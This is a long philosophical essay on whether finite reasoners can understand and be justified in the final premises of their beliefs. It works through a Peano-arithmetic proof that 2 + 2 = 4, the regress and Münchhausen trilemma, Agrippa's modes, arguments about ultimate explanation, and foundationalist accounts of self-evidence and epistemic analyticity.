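# Whether a finite agent can understand the axioms its justified beliefs rest on

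## What the question asks

An axiom is a statement that a formal theory uses without proof. A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all exact enough for a program to check its proofs. Everyday reasoning is less exact, but it also rests on beliefs or assumptions for which the reasoner has no further reason. These are final premises, and axioms are the formal kind. The question is whether a finite agent, meaning a human or machine reasoner with limited memory and time, can understand the final premises on which its justified beliefs rest, and whether those beliefs are justified if it cannot.

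The problem is at least as old as Aristotle. According to Mattey's lecture notes *Foundationalism*, Aristotle held in the *Posterior Analytics* that the best route to scientific knowledge is to demonstrate a conclusion from premises already known. Those premises must be known either by demonstration from earlier premises, which raises the same question about those, or in some other way.

### A proof and what it leaves unproved

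Arithmetic shows the situation on a small scale. Let S mean "the next number", so that 1 abbreviates S(0), 2 abbreviates S(1), 3 abbreviates S(2) and 4 abbreviates S(3). Two axioms govern addition:

- **A1:** x + 0 = x
- **A2:** x + S(y) = S(x + y)

According to A1, adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. According to A2, adding the number after y gives the number after x + y. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then takes six lines:

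1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), because 2 abbreviates S(1).
2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by A2 with x = 2 and y = 1.
3. S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)), because 1 abbreviates S(0).
4. S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)), by A2 with x = 2 and y = 0.
5. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by A1 with x = 2.
6. S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4, by the remaining abbreviations.

Every line of the proof has a reason beside it, and the chain of reasons ends at A1 and A2. The abbreviations only shorten the proof, which could be written without them using more S's. The proof also relies on rules for putting a particular number in place of a variable and for replacing a term with an equal term. Listing these rules as further premises would not remove the reliance on rules. In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan recalls the regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If inferring Q from P required the extra premise that P supports Q, then the enlarged set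 of premises would need another premise linking it to Q, and so on without end. So at some point a reasoner has to use a rule without first adding it to the premises.

A1 and A2 are enough for any particular sum, but they do not yield every general truth about addition. They prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on for each number, yet they do not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. For that, arithmetic needs induction. Let φ(x) be any formula of the language with x as its variable. The induction axiom for φ is:

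*If φ(0), and if for every x φ(x) implies φ(S(x)), then φ(x) for every x.*

Let φ(x) be "0 + x = x". By A1, 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + x = x, then by A2, 0 + S(x) = S(0 + x) = S(x). The induction axiom for φ then implies that 0 + x = x for every x.

There is one such axiom for each formula, and there are infinitely many formulas. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory that also has axioms for multiplication, cannot be replaced by a finite list of axioms in the same language with exactly the same theorems, as Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved in 1952. A finite agent can still write down all the induction axioms at once, because the sentence in italics is a schema, a pattern with a blank for φ. A short program can check whether a given statement fits the pattern. Most instances are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so an agent that accepts "the induction axioms" accepts the pattern and has read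 very few of the axioms individually.

### Three things "understanding an axiom" can mean

An agent may grasp what an axiom means. Someone who grasps A2, for example, can apply it to new numbers and describe what a counterexample would look like. An agent may also recognise that its own beliefs depend on the axiom, and it may be able to say why the axiom is true.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A child who adds on her fingers behaves as A2 requires, since one more finger on the second hand means one more finger in all, but she doesn't know that her sums depend on a general principle. A student who has worked through the six lines above knows where A2 is used, but may be unable to explain why it holds. Someone can even learn from a program's printout which axioms a proof used without being able to read the axioms.

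The derivation shows that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from A1 and A2, but not that anyone's belief in the sum rests on them. Most people learned it by counting or from a teacher. *Infinite Regresses of Justification* (Black 1988) defines a reason in a way that reflects this difference. One belief is a reason for another only if the same person holds both, the content of the first confirms the content of the second, and the person bases the second on the first. The statements from which a logician could derive an agent's beliefs may therefore differ from the agent's own final premises, and only those final premises bear on whether the agent is justified.

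*Comprehension and Knowledge* (Naumov and Ros, 2021) gives a formal treatment of grasping meaning. It describes an agent who cannot tell which of several states the world is in, and who faces sentences that may have several meanings in each state. The agent *knows* a sentence if it is true under every meaning in every state she cannot rule out. She *comprehends* it if, within each of those states, it has the same truth value under every meaning. She therefore comprehends whatever she knows, and K φ → C φ is an axiom of the logic. It follows that an agent who does not comprehend an axiom of arithmetic does not know it either.

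Their example of a robotic guard shows how little this notion of comprehension requires. The guard, Ava, has orders that visitors are to use door X or door Y and wear a badge. The instruction is ambiguous, since the badge may go with both doors or only with door Y. When door X is open, a visitor might come through it without a badge, and the two readings differ on whether that visitor has complied, so Ava does not comprehend the instruction. When she knows that door X is closed, the readings agree in every case that remains possible, so she does comprehend it. She still does not know whether the visitor will comply, so comprehension is weaker than knowledge. She also has not learned which reading whoever gave the orders intended, and in ordinary speech that would count as a gap in her understanding.

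The logic idealises in another way too. One of its rules allows the step from "φ is provable" to "the agent knows φ", so its agents, unlike any finite agent, know every theorem of the logic, however long the proof. The logic captures well the narrow point that knowing a statement requires some grasp of it. It doesn't cover whether an agent sees what its beliefs depend on. Knowing why something is true is also separate. Naumov and Ros liken comprehension to knowing what a sentence means, and they list know-why among the other forms of knowledge, with a logic of its own.

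### Explaining, justifying and proving

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold with regard to its truth. A justified belief can still be false, since good evidence can support a wrong conclusion. Justification also differs from usefulness. Hasan notes that the fact that a belief would make someone happier gives them a practical reason to acquire it but does not justify it in this sense.

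Justifying a belief is different from explaining why it is true. Someone who sees a high reading on a thermometer has an excellent reason to believe that the room is hot, but no explanation of the heat. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) uses the same example to examine why people take a high temperature to cause a high reading and never the reverse. A student who accepts a theorem because it is in a reliable textbook also has an excellent reason to believe it, but no explanation of why it is true. Conversely, someone may guess the true explanation of something by luck and have no justification for believing it.

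A proof differs from both. It shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, and its worth depends on those axioms. If someone replaces A1 with x + 0 = S(x) and changes nothing else, the first four lines of the derivation still hold, but line 5 gives S(S(S(2))). The result is then 2 + 2 = 5, though the steps are as valid as before. Hasan objects to letting unjustified beliefs justify others, which he compares to treating the validity of an argument as enough for the truth of its conclusion.

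Logicians define a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so an axiom is technically a one-line proof of itself. Such a proof gives nobody a reason to believe A2. A proof that the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, would be more useful, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit such proofs.

An agent that cannot explain why A2 is true or derive it from anything else might therefore still be justified in believing it. We can conclude that the agent is not justified only by adding a premise about what justification requires, as the regress argument does.

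### The regress argument

An infinite regress, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, is a series with a first member and no last member, in which each member leads to the next. Reasons seem to generate one. Ask for the reason behind a belief, then for the reason behind that reason, and nothing in the procedure brings it to a halt. Four propositions that produce the regress appear in the account by van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*. In slightly different words they are:

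1. Some beliefs are justified.
2. A belief is justified only if the agent has another belief as a reason for it.
3. Only a belief that is itself justified can justify another.
4. If A is a reason for B, then B is not a reason for A, either directly or by way of other beliefs.

According to proposition 1, at least one belief is justified. Its reason must be another justified belief, which must have its own reason. Since no belief may be repeated in the chain, the chain must continue to new beliefs forever.

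A finite agent eventually runs out of new beliefs to use as support. Suppose it has n explicit beliefs, meaning beliefs it actually holds rather than ones it would accept if asked, and each is supported by another of the n. If we start at any belief and move n times from a belief to one that supports it, we make n + 1 stops, counting the start. Since there are only n beliefs, we must stop at one of them at least twice, and the steps between two of those stops form a circle.

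Four beliefs are enough to see this. Imagine a pupil who believes the following:

| Belief | Its support |
|---|---|
| A. 2 + 2 = 4 | B |
| B. Adding the next number gives the next sum | C |
| C. The textbook is right about arithmetic | D |
| D. The textbook's sums come out right when checked | A |

The pupil believes A, that 2 + 2 = 4, because of B, and she believes B because the textbook contains it. She trusts the textbook (C) because its sums come out right (D), and the sum she has in mind is 2 + 2 = 4. Her chain of reasons is therefore a circle that runs A, B, C, D, A. A circle need not include the belief she started from. If she accepts D only because the textbook's own answer key confirms the sums, then D rests on C and the chain runs A, B, C, D, C. In that case A rests on a circle but isn't part of it. She can avoid a circle only if some belief has no support among the four. For example,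 if she accepts D because she counted some pebbles, the chain ends at D.

In general terms, the result is a fact about graphs, which are diagrams of points joined by arrows. Here each point is a belief, and an arrow runs from each belief to any belief it supports. A finite graph without circles has at least one root, a point that no arrow leads to. In a diagram of beliefs, a root is a belief that no other belief supports. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* relies on the same fact for diagrams of causes, where a root is a variable that nothing else in the model determines.

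Real beliefs usually have several supports, and Berker, in *Coherentism via Graphs*, warns against drawing them as a single chain. Two beliefs may each support a third on their own, or they may do so only together, as A1 and A2 do for 2 + 2 = 4. The finite argument still applies when support branches, because the walk can take any branch at each step and will still run out of new beliefs. But the agent is left with a dense web of beliefs rather than the bare ring that results when each belief has only one support. Berker thinks the bare ring makes the defence of circular support look foolish.

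Berker also distinguishes support from justification. "I will live forever" supports "I will live for two hundred more years" as strongly as one belief can support another, but a person can hold both without being justified in either. The counting argument is only about support. It shows that a finite set of beliefs contains either a circle of support or a belief that no other belief supports, but it does not settle whether either arrangement can justify beliefs.

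It also counts only beliefs as supports. Black rejects that restriction. He holds that a visual experience of something white can itself be a person's reason to believe that he seems to see something white. The chain of reasons may then extend one link past the last belief. It is less clear whether this helps with arithmetic. Counting pebbles may be a reason to believe one sum, but A2 is about all numbers, and no experience displays them all. Ending the chain of beliefs at A2 in this way will probably require a different sort of support, such as an intuition or a grasp of meaning, both of which Berker allows as points in such a diagram.

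Van Cleve's four propositions become inconsistent once a fifth joins them, namely that an agent has finitely many beliefs and that nothing else can serve as its reasons. Each main view gives up one of the five:

- Scepticism in its universal form gives up the claim that some beliefs are justified.
- Foundationalism gives up the demand that every justified belief have another belief as its reason.
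- Positism, van Cleve's name for a view he finds in Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, gives up the demand that whatever justifies a belief be justified itself.
- Theories of entitlement, such as Crispin Wright's, give up the same demand but require the starting point to have some other good standing.
- Coherentism gives up the ban on beliefs that support one another.
- Infinitism gives up the fifth proposition: it accepts chains that are in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* infinite and non-repeating, and many infinitists ask only that each reason be available to the agent, as 1,027,903 − 13 = 1,027,890 is available to people who have never considered it.

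## The case that final premises stay unexplained

A finite chain of reasons either ends or returns to an earlier reason. The sceptic adds that neither kind of chain justifies a belief, so an agent isn't justified in its final premises or in anything that rests on them. The classic version of this argument is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a Pyrrhonian sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible, while Pyrrhonians question whether belief is rational. Replying that we can do without certainty therefore doesn't yet answer Sextus.

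### The modes of Agrippa

Sextus reports five modes, or patterns of argument, which Diogenes Laertius, an ancient historian of philosophy, attributed to a sceptic named Agrippa. Each leads to suspension of judgement:

- **Disagreement:** ordinary people and philosophers dispute the matter without end.
- **Infinite regress:** whatever someone offers as proof needs a further proof, so the argument never gets a starting point.
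- **Relativity:** a thing appears one way or another in relation to whoever judges it, which leaves open what it is like in itself.
- **Hypothesis:** to stop the regress, someone assumes a starting point without arguing for it.
- **Circularity:** the proof of a claim needs support from that same claim.

Sienkiewicz (2013), in *Five Modes of Scepticism*, calls the circular mode "reciprocity". The name fits Sextus's main example, in which two claims each depend on the other for support.

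Sextus combines the modes into a procedure. If nobody can settle a dispute, we should suspend judgement. Otherwise, we ask what settles it. If the dispute is about something people perceive, another perception would be just as open to dispute and would need a third to confirm it, which begins a regress. We could appeal instead to a principle grasped by thought, but people dispute principles too. Confirming it by another principle begins a second regress, and confirming it by perception is circular. A disputant who simply assumes something without proof falls under the mode of hypothesis.

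Sextus's argument from relativity adds little to this. He argues that if objects of thought really had the nature people ascribe to them, nobody would disagree about them. But people also disagree when one side has made a mistake.

Disagreement matters more, since it gives the sceptic a reason to ask for proof. Hardly anyone disputes that 2 + 2 = 4, but the axioms of arithmetic are more open to dispute. Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, rejected the full induction schema because he thought it presupposes the system of numbers it is supposed to describe.

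One of Sextus's three arguments against simply assuming a starting point is that if we should believe a person who assumes something, we should equally believe a person who assumes the opposite. For example, one mathematician may assume A1, x + 0 = x, and another may assume x + 0 = S(x), and the act of assuming favours neither. This is hard to answer because anything that did favour A1 would be a reason for it, so A1 would no longer be a bare assumption.

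He also argues that assuming something without proving it makes it suspect if it is true, and provides an unsound basis for further reasoning if it is false. The first claim is weak, because a missing proof may make us trust the speaker less but doesn't make the assumption less likely to be true.

Finally, Sextus says that if assuming helps at all, we might as well assume the conclusion, and if that is absurd, so is assuming whatever the conclusion depends on. A mathematician can reply that A1 and A2 yield every particular sum, so two assumptions replace infinitely many. This makes arithmetic easier to survey and gives critics plenty of consequences to check, but it doesn't by itself make the axioms credible. Since the axioms entail all those sums, they can't be more probable than the sums taken together.

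### Albert's trilemma

In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert gave the argument a shorter form, the Münchhausen trilemma. He named it after the baron in the tall tale who pulls himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. Anyone who wants a certain justification must choose between a regress that nobody can complete, a circle that uses what it is meant to establish, and stopping at some point. Albert thinks stopping is feasible but arbitrary. It suspends the principle of sufficient reason, the principle that everything has a reason why it is so and not otherwise.

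Because Albert leaves out disagreement and relativity, his argument doesn't depend on a dispute. It requires only someone who wants a secure foundation, so it applies to 2 + 2 = 4 as much as to induction. He also extends it beyond deductive proof to inductive, causal and every other kind of justification, and to rules of inference as well as premises.

Albert's conclusion is weaker than Sextus's, however. Albert rules out justification that gives certainty, but he still holds beliefs. His argument does not count against someone who is 99 per cent confident in A2 and claims no more than that. Sextus would ask why 99 per cent confidence is more reasonable than 50.

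### The problem of the criterion

To answer Sextus, the person needs a standard for how confident to be. This raises the problem of the criterion, which is that we seem to need a criterion to tell which of our beliefs are knowledge, and examples of knowledge to tell whether the criterion is right. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Worley 2021) illustrates this with a ruler. Someone who measures a thing at three inches relies on the ruler being accurate, and we can ask how she knows that it is. In arithmetic, someone who accepts A2 because it is obvious relies on the standard that obvious statements of this sort are true. If she defends that standard by listing obvious statements that are true, her list will include A2 and others like it.

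Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, recommended starting from particular cases of knowledge and working towards a criterion. He admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic.

In a comment on Worley's post, Abram Demski objects that the problem mixes several questions: whether anything is certain, how people come to know things, what they ought to believe, and how to avoid the regress. An answer to one may leave the others open. People who hold beliefs in degrees of probability do not need anything to be certain. A psychologist might explain how children come to accept A2 without showing that they ought to. Demski's distinctions make the problem much less mysterious, but they leave open the question Sextus presses, which is what people ought to believe.

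### Why a final theory cannot explain itself

Even if the sceptic is wrong about justification, final premises might still lack an explanation. *Why Is There Something, Rather Than Nothing?* (2018) describes a regress of explanations that resembles the regress of reasons. Whatever reason someone gives for the existence of the universe, we can ask why that reason holds.

Nicholas Rescher made the difficulty exact in *The Price of an Ultimate Theory*, a paper of 2000, and Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, puts his argument into symbols. In words, let T be the proposed final theory, and count T itself among the facts. The argument uses four principles:

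- **Sufficient reason:** for every fact there is a fact that explains it.
- **Comprehensiveness:** T explains every fact.
- **Finality:** no fact other than T explains T.
- **Noncircularity:** no fact explains itself.

Comprehensiveness is much stronger than sufficient reason, because each fact could have some explanation without any one theory explaining them all. Similarly, every natural number has a larger one, but no natural number is larger than all of them. Vidal compares this difference to that between a potential and an actual infinity.

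There are two routes to a contradiction. The shorter one starts from comprehensiveness:

1. T explains every fact.
2. T is a fact.
3. So T explains T, which contradicts noncircularity.

The other route starts from sufficient reason and doesn't need comprehensiveness:

1. T is a fact, so some fact explains T.
2. By finality, no fact other than T explains T.
3. So T explains T, which contradicts noncircularity.

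Giving up finality therefore does not rescue a comprehensive theory, because a comprehensive T would still have to explain itself even if some deeper theory explained it. A theorist who keeps finality and noncircularity has to give up both comprehensiveness and sufficient reason, so T becomes a brute fact, one with no explanation. One who keeps sufficient reason and noncircularity has to give up a final theory, and explanations might then go on forever, which Vidal considers logically possible.

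Rescher gives up noncircularity, but only in one sense of "explain". In *Optimalism and Axiological Metaphysics* (2000), he takes it as clear that explaining one fact requires other facts. For a final theory, he allows a second kind of explanation, which he calls systemic. A theory has a systemic explanation when it fits its consequences best, by standards such as simplicity and uniformity. But a final theory's consequences may be evidence for it without explaining it, the way a thermometer reading is evidence of heat.

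Other philosophers deny that everything must have an explanation. *Sufficient reason and reason enough* (2014) argues that the principle of sufficient reason is neither a necessary truth nor a physical law. *An Axiological Ultimate Explanation for Existence* (Moghri 2023) defends a weaker rule, that we should suppose there is an explanation unless evidence shows that there cannot be one. Even Leibniz, the principle's best-known defender, added that the reasons "usually cannot be known by us". An agent can do no more with an explanation it can never know than with a brute fact.

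Vidal's version concerns only facts about the physical world, so it does not directly apply to arithmetic. Moghri gives a reason to extend it. He holds that the Peano axioms explain why 2 + 2 = 4, but not the other way around. If explanation in arithmetic has a direction, we can ask what explains the axioms, and deriving them from themselves would be circular.

### Principles that fall under themselves

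Nozick (1981), in *Why is there something rather than nothing?*, proposed a way to end the regress without a brute fact. His example, as Moghri reports it, is the principle of fecundity, which states that all possibilities obtain. The principle's own truth is one of these possibilities, so if the principle is true, it applies to itself and accounts for its own truth.

Falling under itself does not make a principle true. "Every English sentence is true" is an English sentence, so it falls under itself, but it is false.

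A defender of Nozick can answer that self-subsumption is an explanation, not a proof, and that every explanation assumes its premises are true. For example, heat explains a thermometer reading only if the room is hot. This reply is fair, but it means self-subsumption helps only someone who already accepts the principle. Moghri notes that philosophers generally regard this kind of self-explanation as dubious, and he tries to build a better one on facts about value.

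Kappes, in *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation*, collects the usual arguments that nothing explains itself. A fact that explained itself would hold because it holds, depend on itself and be a reason for itself, and none of these seems possible. Kappes thinks these arguments don't rule out self-explanation entirely. An ordinary explanation has a base, which contains the reasons, and a link, which connects the base to the result. When a rose is red because it is crimson, the base is its being crimson, and the link is that being crimson makes it red. The link helps explain the result without being one of the reasons for it, so the arguments don't apply to it.

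Kappes then describes explanations that have a link but an empty base. For instance, it may be part of the nature of "or" and "not" that either the sun is shining or it isn't. In that case there is an explanation of why this is so, although no further fact serves as a reason for it.

A2 might have an explanation of this sort if it is part of the nature of addition that x + S(y) = S(x + y). One can still ask why the link between addition's nature and A2 holds, and Kappes explores whether a fact could be the link in its own explanation. If some facts can, a chain of explanations may end without leaving anything unexplained. The agent would still have to know that addition has this nature, so the sceptic's argument about justification is unaffected.

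### A diagonal argument about explanations

Prost (2020), in *The Epistemic Landscape*, argues from the number of possible explanations that some phenomena have no explanation. He assumes that an explanation is a sentence tied to a particular phenomenon, so explaining where shell A lands and where shell B lands takes two explanations, even if both come from Newton's mechanics. He also assumes that an explanation is itself a phenomenon, since someone has written it on paper or stored it on a disk.

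Sentences are finite strings of letters, so we can number all the explanations 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every set S of natural numbers, we can ask whether explanation i has a connection to any explanation whose number is in S. There are more sets of natural numbers than natural numbers, as Georg Cantor proved with his diagonal argument. Suppose someone lists the sets as S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and let D be the set of every number n that is not in Sₙ. D differs from each Sₙ on whether it contains n, so D is not on the list. Prost concludes that there are more phenomena than explanations, and that infinitely many phenomena have no explanation.

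The argument depends heavily on giving each phenomenon a separate explanation, but a general explanation can cover more cases than anyone could list. Prost's own questions are an example. Once we know which explanations are connected to explanation i, we can answer the question for every S by checking whether S contains the number of one of them. Most of these sets have no finite description, so nobody could ask about each one individually.

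Even if we accept Prost's way of counting, it has no bearing on axioms. Each axiom of Peano arithmetic is a finite formula, and a program can list them all, so there are no more axioms than natural numbers. Counting them therefore doesn't rule out a separate explanation for each one. Rescher's argument bears on axioms much more directly. Gödel's theorems also use a diagonal construction, but they limit what a theory can prove about its own axioms, not whether those axioms can be explained.

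### Replies to the sceptic

Anyone who argues from the trilemma assumes that a justified belief needs a reason, that circular arguments and endless chains of reasons don't supply one, and that the conclusion follows by the rules of logic. If nothing is justified, these assumptions aren't either. Albert conceded that his result is not certain and suggested that it stand until someone produces a truth whose justification is certain.

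A better answer for the sceptic is that she doesn't have to believe the premises. She borrows them from people who think their beliefs are justified and shows those people what follows from them. Demski recalls the traditional comparison of the argument to a ladder that the sceptic climbs and then kicks away.

A sceptical argument built on borrowed premises troubles only people who hold those premises, though. Foundationalists deny that every justified belief needs another belief to support it. Others may find that their principles are inconsistent, but they can choose which one to drop, and "some beliefs are justified" is hardly the least credible. Demski would teach the regress to beginners as a warning against naive assumptions about justification. The sceptic can demand a reason for dropping one principle rather than another, but if she means that no choice is legitimate without a reason,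 she is relying on the principle in dispute.

Drawing on how people actually challenge one another, Michael Williams argues in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) that a belief may stand by default until there is a specific reason to doubt it. Only then does the believer have to defend it or give it up. The sceptic, by contrast, assumes that a person needs grounds before she may believe anything. On Williams's view, someone who keeps asking "How do you know?" without a specific reason for doubt has not made a real challenge, so the regress never starts. For example, A2 would be in good standing until someone derived a contradiction from it or found a sum for which it gives the wrong answer. Any default can lose its standing, unlike Wittgenstein's hinge commitments, which people do not seriously doubt.

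The sceptic will ask which beliefs are justified by default. If all of them are, then so is the false belief that x + 0 = S(x), at least until someone challenges it. If only some are, she will ask what sets them apart. Williams can say that it depends on the context and that the believer doesn't have to know what it is, but that is already a substantial theory of justification. The sceptic can also provide the specific doubt that Williams requires. Nelson raised a definite objection to induction, and after that the induction schema was no longer justified by default. Williams's reply therefore protects A1 and A2 better than it protects induction.

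Demski similarly argues that an agent keeps working as it has so far, and doesn't lose its knowledge just because it can't justify it. The exception he makes is an agent that can modify itself, which might discard whatever it failed to justify. The sceptic can grant all of this, because prejudices also survive without justification, and their survival doesn't make them reasonable.

Albert and Karl Popper gave up justification in favor of criticism. In their view, called critical rationalism, people propose conjectures without any foundation and then try to refute them. They may stop the chain of reasons anywhere, as long as they are willing to reopen the question. Popper applied this even to the observation reports that scientists use to test theories, which they accept provisionally and can test further. On this view, an axiom is a conjecture that mathematicians keep because nobody has managed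 to refute it.

But a refutation needs premises too. If a critic rejects x + 0 = S(x) because it leads to 2 + 2 = 5, she has to accept that 2 + 2 is not 5 and that the derivation is correct. If nothing justifies her in accepting these, the sceptic sees no reason to side with her over the person she is criticising. The sceptic can also ask whether surviving tests is a reason to think a conjecture such as A2 true. If it is, we are justifying A2 after all, and relying on a premise about what tests show. If it isn't, it is unclear why anyone should rely on A2 rather than on an untested rival.

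Popper accepted that surviving tests does not make a theory likely to be true, but he still thought it rational to prefer the best-tested theory when we have to act. That reason is practical, so in giving it he concedes the sceptic's point about justification. The concession matters less to the critical rationalist than it would to most people, because she goes on using A2 as before and can say what would make her give it up.

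## Foundationalism and the self-evidence of axioms

Foundationalists agree with the sceptic that chains of reasons end, but they don't think this is a defect. In their view, some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and these basic beliefs support the rest. They still have to explain what justifies a basic belief. For an axiom such as A2, x + S(y) = S(x + y), the traditional answer is that understanding it is enough to justify believing it, because anyone who understands it can see that it is true without deriving it from anything else.

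### First principles without proof

Van Cleve traces the regress argument for basic beliefs to Aristotle. In the first book of the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle discusses people who assume that all knowledge comes from demonstration. Some conclude from the regress that nobody knows anything, and others accept circular demonstrations. Aristotle rejects the assumption and holds that people know first premises without demonstrating them. These premises must be true and must explain the conclusions that follow from them, and there must be no prior premises from which to demonstrate them.

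The last chapter of the work describes how people come to know these premises. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing form experience, and from experience the mind comes to grasp something general. Aristotle compares this to a rout in battle, where one soldier makes a stand, then another, until the line has formed again. He calls the resulting state *nous*, which translators render as "intuition", "comprehension" or "understanding". A child who keeps adding pebbles to piles might come to know A2 in this way.

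Interpreters disagree about whether *nous* is a faculty by which people recognize that a principle is true or only the state of knowing it. If it is only the state, Aristotle has described how people arrive at first principles, but Sextus could still ask why they arrive at true ones.

Gottlob Frege, the German logician who tried to derive arithmetic from logic, thought that how people arrive at a truth does not affect its justification. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he called a truth a priori if it can be proved from general laws that neither need nor admit of proof. He would not have accepted A2 as such a law, because he meant to prove it from definitions and laws of logic. He required the laws of logic themselves to be self-evident. Tyler Burge reads him as holding that self-evidence differs from a feeling of obviousness, and that a person who grasps a law incompletely may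 therefore fail to see that it is self-evident.

In 1964 Kurt Gödel wrote that we have something like a perception of the objects of set theory, since its axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". He saw no reason to trust this mathematical intuition less than the senses, but he also accepted that axioms can gain support from their consequences.

The comparison has an obvious weak point because a table affects our eyes, while a set doesn't affect anything. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) uses this difference to match perception and intuition to different kinds of truth. Perception responds to our surroundings, so it suits truths about how things happen to be. Intuition doesn't, so if it justifies anything, it suits truths that hold whatever the surroundings are. This explains why we shouldn't rely on intuition about the weather,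 but not why intuition should be right about sets, since a faculty that doesn't respond to its surroundings could be wrong about necessary truths every time.

### Accepting a principle as part of having a concept

Many philosophers have hoped to explain a priori justification without such a faculty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, this kind of justification comes from merely understanding or thinking about a proposition. Boghossian (2003), in *Epistemic Analyticity*, calls a sentence epistemically analytic if grasping its meaning can be enough to justify believing it. He doesn't claim that meaning alone makes any sentence true. A person may be justified in believing that all squares have four sides just by understanding the words, even though facts about squares are what make it true.

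In the simplest cases, a person can see that a sentence is true by exchanging synonyms. Someone who knows that "bachelor" means "unmarried male" can turn "All bachelors are unmarried males" into "All unmarried males are unmarried males", which is a truth of logic. Synonymous sentences are either both true or both false, so the original is true too. This reasoning relies on logic and on a link between meaning and truth without explaining either. It also fails for sentences such as "Whatever is red all over is not blue", which no exchange of synonyms turns into a truth of logic.

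For logic, Boghossian appeals to implicit definition, in which people give a word its meaning by treating certain sentences as true or certain inferences as valid. For example, someone means *if* by "if" partly because she is willing to infer q from p and "if p, then q", an inference called modus ponens.

Laurence Bonjour objects that such definitions presuppose the knowledge they are meant to explain. Suppose someone stipulates that "40@8 = 5" is true to convey that @ stands for division. A reader who did not already believe that 40 divided by 8 is 5 would have no reason to interpret @ that way, so the stipulation can't justify the belief. Ebert (2005), in *Transmission of warrant-failure and the notion of epistemic analyticity*, raises a related objection to Boghossian, that the argument from a definition to a logical principle fails to pass justification on to its conclusion.

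Boghossian answers that people usually know what their own words mean without inferring it, and that his critics give no reason to make an exception here. But he concedes that an argument from definitions can't be the basic explanation, because it uses the rules of inference it is meant to justify. He therefore proposes that having a concept can justify an inference directly. If nobody can think *if* thoughts without being willing to reason by modus ponens, then a thinker does nothing wrong in reasoning that way, even if she has no argument for the rule.

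As it stands, this would justify conclusions that nobody becomes entitled to by acquiring a word. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which has two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. With these rules we can go from 2 + 2 = 4 to "2 + 2 = 4 tonk 2 + 2 = 5" and then to 2 + 2 = 5. Michael Dummett's example is "boche", a slur whose rules lead from "German" to "cruel".

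Boghossian thinks it is still not enough for the rules never to lead from a truth to a falsehood. He invents the word "flurg" and gives it two rules. We may call any elliptic equation flurg, and we may infer that any flurg equation has a matching modular form. Both rules are safe, because mathematicians have proved that elliptic equations do have matching modular forms. Andrew Wiles proved a large part of this result on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem, and inventing the word "flurg" could not have replaced his proof.

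According to Boghossian, the problem with the concept *flurg* is that nobody can have it and still ask whether anything is flurg. A physicist can have the concept of a neutrino and doubt that there are any, because her concept commits her only to the claim that if anything behaves as the theory describes, neutrinos do. Whenever a conditional version of a concept is available, he argues, we should use it, and the unconditional version is defective and entitles nobody to anything. A few logical concepts have no conditional version, since we need *if* and *there is* to state a condition. These are the concepts whose rules we may follow simply because we have them.

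The concepts of arithmetic, however, do have conditional versions. If there are a first object, an operation leading from each object to the next, and another operation that together behave as A1 and A2 describe, then 0, S and + are that object and those operations. Someone can understand this conditional and still doubt that there is an endless series of objects to serve as the numbers. Boghossian works out his account only for logic, but if we apply his rule to arithmetic, understanding the symbols justifies the conditional and not A2. Understanding would then justify the steps of the proof that 2 + 2 = 4, but not the axioms it starts from.

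A second kind of account comes closer to A2. Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, points out that understanding a proposition can be a good ground for believing it even if believing it isn't part of understanding it. For example, the definition of a quadrilateral includes four line segments joined end to end but not interior angles, yet a person who grasps the definition can work out that a quadrilateral has four interior angles. He also uses Elijah Chudnoff's example of a person who imagines moving two circles of different sizes around and comes to see that they never cross at more than two points.

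We can treat A2 the same way. If we add one stone to the end of a row of x stones followed by a row of y stones, the second row grows by one, and so does the whole. This holds however many stones there are, and someone who notices this has a reason to believe A2 for every number after imagining only a few. This seems to me the best case for saying that understanding justifies an axiom, although the doubt about whether the numbers go on forever remains.

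Sometimes a statement strikes a person as true without her working anything out. Boghossian now appeals to intuitions in these cases. He had earlier tried to do without them, and the change brings him back fairly close to Gödel. He takes an intuition to be a state in which something seems true to a person before she has judged whether it is. He compares it to the moment when "The horse raced past the barn fell" stops sounding ungrammatical and starts to make sense.

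### "Every vixen is a vixen"

If accepting a sentence is part of understanding it, then nobody who understands it can reject it. Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that people can understand even "Every vixen is a vixen" and still reject it, and he imagines two competent speakers of English who do.

Peter believes that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, and therefore no vixens. He concludes that the sentence is false.

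Stephen holds a theory of vagueness on which "It is a vixen" is neither true nor false of an animal that is a borderline case of a vixen. "If it is a vixen, it is a vixen" is then neither true nor false of that animal either. A generalisation with an instance like that isn't true, so he does not accept that every vixen is a vixen.

We may think that Peter is wrong about foxes and Stephen about logic, but both understand "every" and "vixen". Williamson makes the same argument about "and". An expert might doubt, for theoretical reasons, that "Mary ate the apple and the pear" implies "Mary ate the apple", and still understand the word.

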